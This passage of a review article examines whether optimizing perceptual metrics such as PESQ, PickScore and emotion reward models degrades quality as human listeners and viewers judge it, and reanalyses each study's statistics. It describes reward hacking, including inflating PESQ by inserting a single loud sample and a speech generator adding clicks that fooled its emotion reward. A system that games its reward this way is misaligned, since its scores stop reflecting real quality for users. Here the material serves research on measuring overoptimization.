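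The noisy input is the right baseline because a network that did nothing would return it unchanged. The processing made the recordings worse for listeners. The test used only ten experts and ten samples, but the effect is large and consistent with the POLQA and DNSMOS scores. However, ESTOI, a measure of intelligibility, rose from 0.79 to 0.84, so a study that used ESTOI as its judge model would have reported a success.

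The same researchers raised PESQ scores by replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666, which makes a loud click, and changing nothing else. The score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024. PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings using their total power. The one huge value dominates that total, so PESQ gets the level of the noisy recording wrong and underestimates how far it is from the clean one. The click itself doesn't lower the score because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero.

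They also recorded a full optimization curve, but without human listeners. Over 25,000 steps, they directly adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings to improve their scores on the differentiable copy of PESQ. On average, the original PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. On some recordings, even the original PESQ eventually fell while the copy's score kept improving. In those cases, the copy is the proxy, the original is the gold standard, and the optimizer has exploited small differences between two versions of the same metric.

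The researchers say that nobody would deploy a network trained this way. Developers usually combine PESQ with other training objectives that limit its effect, so the result shows that PESQ can fail badly but not how much harm it does in ordinary use.

### How much of the score to use

In September 2026 the Hamburg group returned to that question in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026), testing two noise-removal systems in which PESQ was only one part of the objective. The first, SB-SGMSE+, is a diffusion model, tested in three versions with no weight, a medium weight and a high weight on PESQ. The second, SEMamba, was trained with and without a second network that learns to imitate PESQ.

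Twelve audio experts sat in a soundproof booth with headphones and picked the better-sounding of two clips, all set to the same loudness. Each judged 48 pairs, plus eight for practice and attention checks. Half of the source recordings resembled the training data and half came from a harder, unfamiliar collection. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices among the three diffusion versions. Its strengths add up to 1, and the chance that one version beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two:

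| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, familiar / unfamiliar | POLQA, familiar / unfamiliar | DistillMOS, familiar / unfamiliar | Listeners' strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 / 1.85 | 4.32 / 2.98 | 3.90 / 4.16 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 / 2.26 | 4.40 / 3.13 | 3.78 / 4.11 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 / 2.32 | 4.22 / 2.77 | 3.73 / 3.79 | 0.095 |

As the weight on PESQ increases, the PESQ score rises but listeners' preference for the result falls. The preference strengths imply that listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the medium-weight version 59% of the time (a distance of 0.33 JND) and over the high-weight version 85% of the time (1.57 JND).

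POLQA scores peak at the medium weight on both collections, while scores from DistillMOS, a predictor of listeners' ratings, peak at zero, as the listeners' own ratings do. POLQA is a descendant of PESQ and works in a similar way, so error shared with PESQ is a plausible reason for the difference, although SCOREQ, a separate speech predictor that needs no clean recording, also scored the medium version highest. A developer who had used POLQA or SCOREQ as the gold standard would have chosen the medium weight, which the panel liked less than a weight of zero.

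A panel of the usual metrics would have been worse. Many papers on noise removal report PESQ alongside three composite scores, for the voice, the background and the overall impression. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounts for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variance in the weighted sums behind those scores, so the four metrics largely measure the same thing.

The harm from a high weight is well established, but the difference between no weight and medium weight is less certain. If the 576 judgements were spread evenly over the four kinds of comparison, each kind received 144, and 59% is about 2.2 standard errors from an even split. But three listeners judged each pair of clips, and their answers are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the 2.2 to 1.8. The 59% is also an average over familiar recordings, where the two versions were close, and unfamiliar ones, where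 they were further apart.

The SEMamba result has the same weakness. Listeners preferred the version without the PESQ imitator (p = 0.030), but the binomial test behind that figure treats every choice as independent. If the test was two-sided, a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same pair raises the p-value to about 0.07, and any correlation above roughly 0.11 raises it past the usual limit of 0.05. These estimates leave out any further correlation from the same twelve people making all the choices. The imitator raised PESQ by 0.07 on familiar recordings but lowered it by 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, probably because it had learned only from the familiar kind.

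Comparing three weights shows how the finished system changes as developers give PESQ more influence, which helps them set the weight. Finding when the sound began to get worse during training would require comparing checkpoints. Sound quality could also peak at a small weight that nobody tested.

### Gains in one quality, losses in another

Two studies asked their panels separate questions about the quality that the reward targeted and a quality that it might damage. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) did this for images in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They first built TIA2, a benchmark of 550 prompts with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures for each. Three annotators labelled every picture as a good or bad fit to its prompt.

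Existing rewards varied in how well they predicted these labels. For prompts that specify a number of objects, such as "three deer", PickScore scored a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one 73% of the time, compared with 66% for ImageReward, 60% for CLIP and 50% for guessing.

The researchers' remedy, TextNorm, compares the requested prompt with near misses. If r₀ is the reward for the picture with the real prompt, and r₁, r₂ and so on are its rewards with altered prompts, the new reward is

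exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₂/τ) + …)

where τ controls how sharply the reward responds to differences. A picture that suits "two deer" as well as it suits "three deer" can't score more than one half, however attractive it is. TextNorm applies this to both ImageReward and PickScore and combines the results.

The researchers then tuned the generator with reinforcement learning on TextNorm and had three annotators compare it with the original. Each annotator judged 60 sets of four pictures. On fit to the prompt, the annotators preferred the tuned generator in 51% of judgements and the original in 15%, with the rest tied. On image quality, they preferred the tuned generator in 21% and the original in 33%. The reward seems to have improved fit to the prompt at the expense of image quality.

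The second result doesn't survive a check for clustering. Count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The 60 sets came from only 30 prompts, so each prompt has six answers, and a correlation of 0.2 between them doubles the variance of the average:

| Tuned generator against the original | Average | 95% interval if answers are independent | 95% interval with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
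| Fit to the prompt | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.51 |
| Image quality | −0.12 | −0.23 to −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.03 |

The improvement in fit is well supported, but the loss of quality stops being statistically significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.06. It very likely does, because a generator that draws one prompt badly will tend to draw it badly in both sets. Three annotators also can't represent people in general. The loss may well be real, but this evidence is only enough to suspect it. Kim and colleagues accept the loss and attribute it to their use of the TIA2 labels to set TextNorm's parameters, since the people who made those labels mainly judged fit.

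A study of emotional speech has a similar pattern and a similar problem. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, tuned the speech generator CosyVoice 2 on a reward model that recognizes emotions. They noticed that the generator had begun to insert mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model took for feeling. Twenty native speakers of Mandarin then rated 50 sentences from each system for emotion and for naturalness, from 1 to 5:

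| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Tuned on the ordinary reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Tuned on a more robust reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Wang and colleagues treat the third row as reward hacking and describe its naturalness as substantially lower than the second row's, but the intervals don't support such a strong description. The difference is −0.11, with an interval of −0.26 to 0.04 if the two averages are treated as independent. Compared with the original generator, naturalness changed by −0.04, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.10, which is compatible with a small decline, no change or a small gain.

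Listeners did rate emotion 0.38 points higher, so the training achieved part of its purpose even with the faulty reward. The best-supported finding is that the more robust reward model, which the researchers trained on mixed and deliberately disturbed examples, raised both ratings above those of the original generator. The evidence may be stronger than it appears in the table, because the same 20 people rated all four systems, and comparing each listener's ratings of the same sentence would narrow the intervals.

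### Testing the remedy instead of the damage

Papers about reward hacking usually propose a fix, and their human tests tend to compare a model trained with the fix to one that hacks the reward. In the 2026 conference paper *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim argue that hacking happens where a reward model is "sharp", meaning that a tiny change to the picture causes a large drop in score. They train the generator on approximately the lowest score within a small neighbourhood of each picture, so that it gains little from a narrow spike in the reward.

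Seventeen people compared pictures from generators trained on the preference reward HPSv2 with and without the remedy. Across four combinations of generator and training method, they preferred the pictures made with the remedy in 57% to 65% of comparisons on looks and 57% to 68% on fit to the prompt. The researchers say the test is too small for definite conclusions. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error with 17 people is at least 3.8 points, however many pictures they see, so the results near 57% are borderline and those near 65% are fairly safe.

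Even a perfect version of this test could not show that ordinary training had harmed the pictures, because nobody compared them with the untuned generator's. The test also doesn't show a conflict between the proxy and human judgment, because the panel preferred the generators with the remedy, which also raised their HPSv2 scores.

The evidence of hacking comes from judge models and is mixed. In one experiment, ordinary training with AlignProp raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93. PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, but ImageReward rose from −0.069 to 0.032.

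Kim and colleagues also did not have people directly compare the original generator with those tuned on plain ImageReward or PickScore, but their figures allow an indirect comparison. On image quality, the generator tuned on TextNorm lost to the original by 12 percentage points and to the one tuned on PickScore by 37. On fit, it beat the original by 36 points and the PickScore one by 17. If image quality and fit can each be measured on a single scale, the generator tuned on PickScore was better than the original on both. By the same reasoning, the generator tuned on ImageReward was also better than the original on both, but by less.

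The paper illustrates overoptimization with badly damaged pictures, but its panel's answers provide no evidence that training on PickScore reduced quality below the starting level in the versions people saw. The researchers had picked the earliest checkpoint at which the most pictures outscored the original model's, which may have been before the damage began.

By contrast, Li and colleagues compared their tuned generator with the untuned one. Their reward, a program that checks coloured shapes, isn't perceptual, but their test is a good model for studies of rewards that are. Both generators started from the same random seed for each prompt. The annotators didn't know which generator had produced which output, and each saw the pairs in a different random order with the sides shuffled. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling prompts, published the agreement between each pair of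 annotators, and reported results for each kind of prompt.

On 160 prompts unrelated to the shapes, the tuned generator had a win rate of 71.6%, counting ties as half, with an interval of 65.9% to 77.1%. The interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of annotators. Each of the three annotators preferred the tuned generator on every kind of prompt, so the result is less likely to come from one annotator's unusual taste.

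People clearly preferred the generator after training, but the judge models' scores were mixed. On their own sets of prompts, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 rose, while HPSv2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.294 and the aesthetic score fell from 5.52 to 5.48. A study that used HPSv2.1 as its gold standard would have reported a slight decline.

### The studies side by side

| Study | What people judged | Raters | Items | Agreement reported | Checkpoints |
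|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Which image is better, with the original in view | 25 | 20 photographs, 4,400 pairs | No | 1 for each of 44 networks |
| Kim and colleagues | Fit to the prompt; image quality | 3 | 60 sets of pictures from 30 prompts | No | 1 per tuned generator |
| Li and colleagues | Which image they prefer, given the prompt | 3 | 200 prompts per comparison | 83.8% without ties; kappa 0.49 | 1 per tuned generator |
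| Kim and Sim | Looks; fit to the prompt | 17 | 4 pairs of generators | No | 1 per tuned generator |
| de Oliveira and colleagues (2024) | Sound quality, from 0 to 100 | 10 | 10 samples | No | 1 per network |
| de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) | Which clip sounds better | 12 | 60 recordings | No | 1 for each of 5 versions |
| Wang and colleagues (*RRPO*) | Emotion; naturalness | 20 | 50 sentences | No | 1 per system |

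Only the two PESQ studies show a clear decline in quality as judged by people. The network trained on PESQ alone made recordings worse than the unprocessed originals, and a high weight on PESQ made a working system worse than the same system without it. The networks that ranked below the one trained on absolute error in the 2020 image study probably declined too. The evidence is too weak to tell whether image quality declined under TextNorm or naturalness declined under the emotion reward.

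The correlations in the 2020 study are evidence of a gap between metrics and people's judgments, whether or not any network got worse. Kim and Sim's panel is evidence only that people prefer the remedy, not of a gap or a decline. People can also like the results of optimization, as they did with Li and colleagues' generator and the speech generator that Chen and colleagues tuned on UTMOS.

None of the seven studies collected human judgments of more than one checkpoint from the same training run, so none traces a full curve. They also don't report optimization distance alongside the human results, so α and β can't be fitted. Kim and colleagues came close by having annotators judge best-of-n pictures selected from 16, 64 and 256 candidates, but the annotators only compared pictures selected by different rewards at the same n. Comparing pictures selected with PickScore from 256 candidates against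 those selected from 16 would have shown directly whether selecting from more candidates made the pictures worse.

Their TIA2 labels do contain the beginnings of a human-judged curve. The paper reports average precision among the 25, 10 and 5 highest-scoring of the 50 pictures for each prompt. This is close to the share of good pictures among those kept, with extra weight on the top of the list. Keeping a fixed fraction of the outputs has a known divergence, so each cut corresponds to an optimization distance. For the prompts that specify a number of objects:

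| Pictures kept | d | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 of 50 | 0.83 | 0.550 | 0.570 | 0.650 |
| Top 10 of 50 | 1.27 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.702 |
| Top 5 of 50 | 1.52 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.711 |

The pictures fit their prompts better as the selection gets stricter, even with CLIP, though the gains shrink. The last step with ImageReward adds only 0.006. The same holds for the benchmark's other two groups of prompts, so there is no sign of overoptimization in prompt fit over this short range.

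The labels are public, so anyone could compute the whole curve up to n = 50 with the method that Aouad and colleagues applied to a judge model's scores. The curve would stop at a distance of about 1.7 and show only how well the images fit the prompt. Finding out whether the images also look worse at that distance would require new judgements of all 27,500 or a sample.
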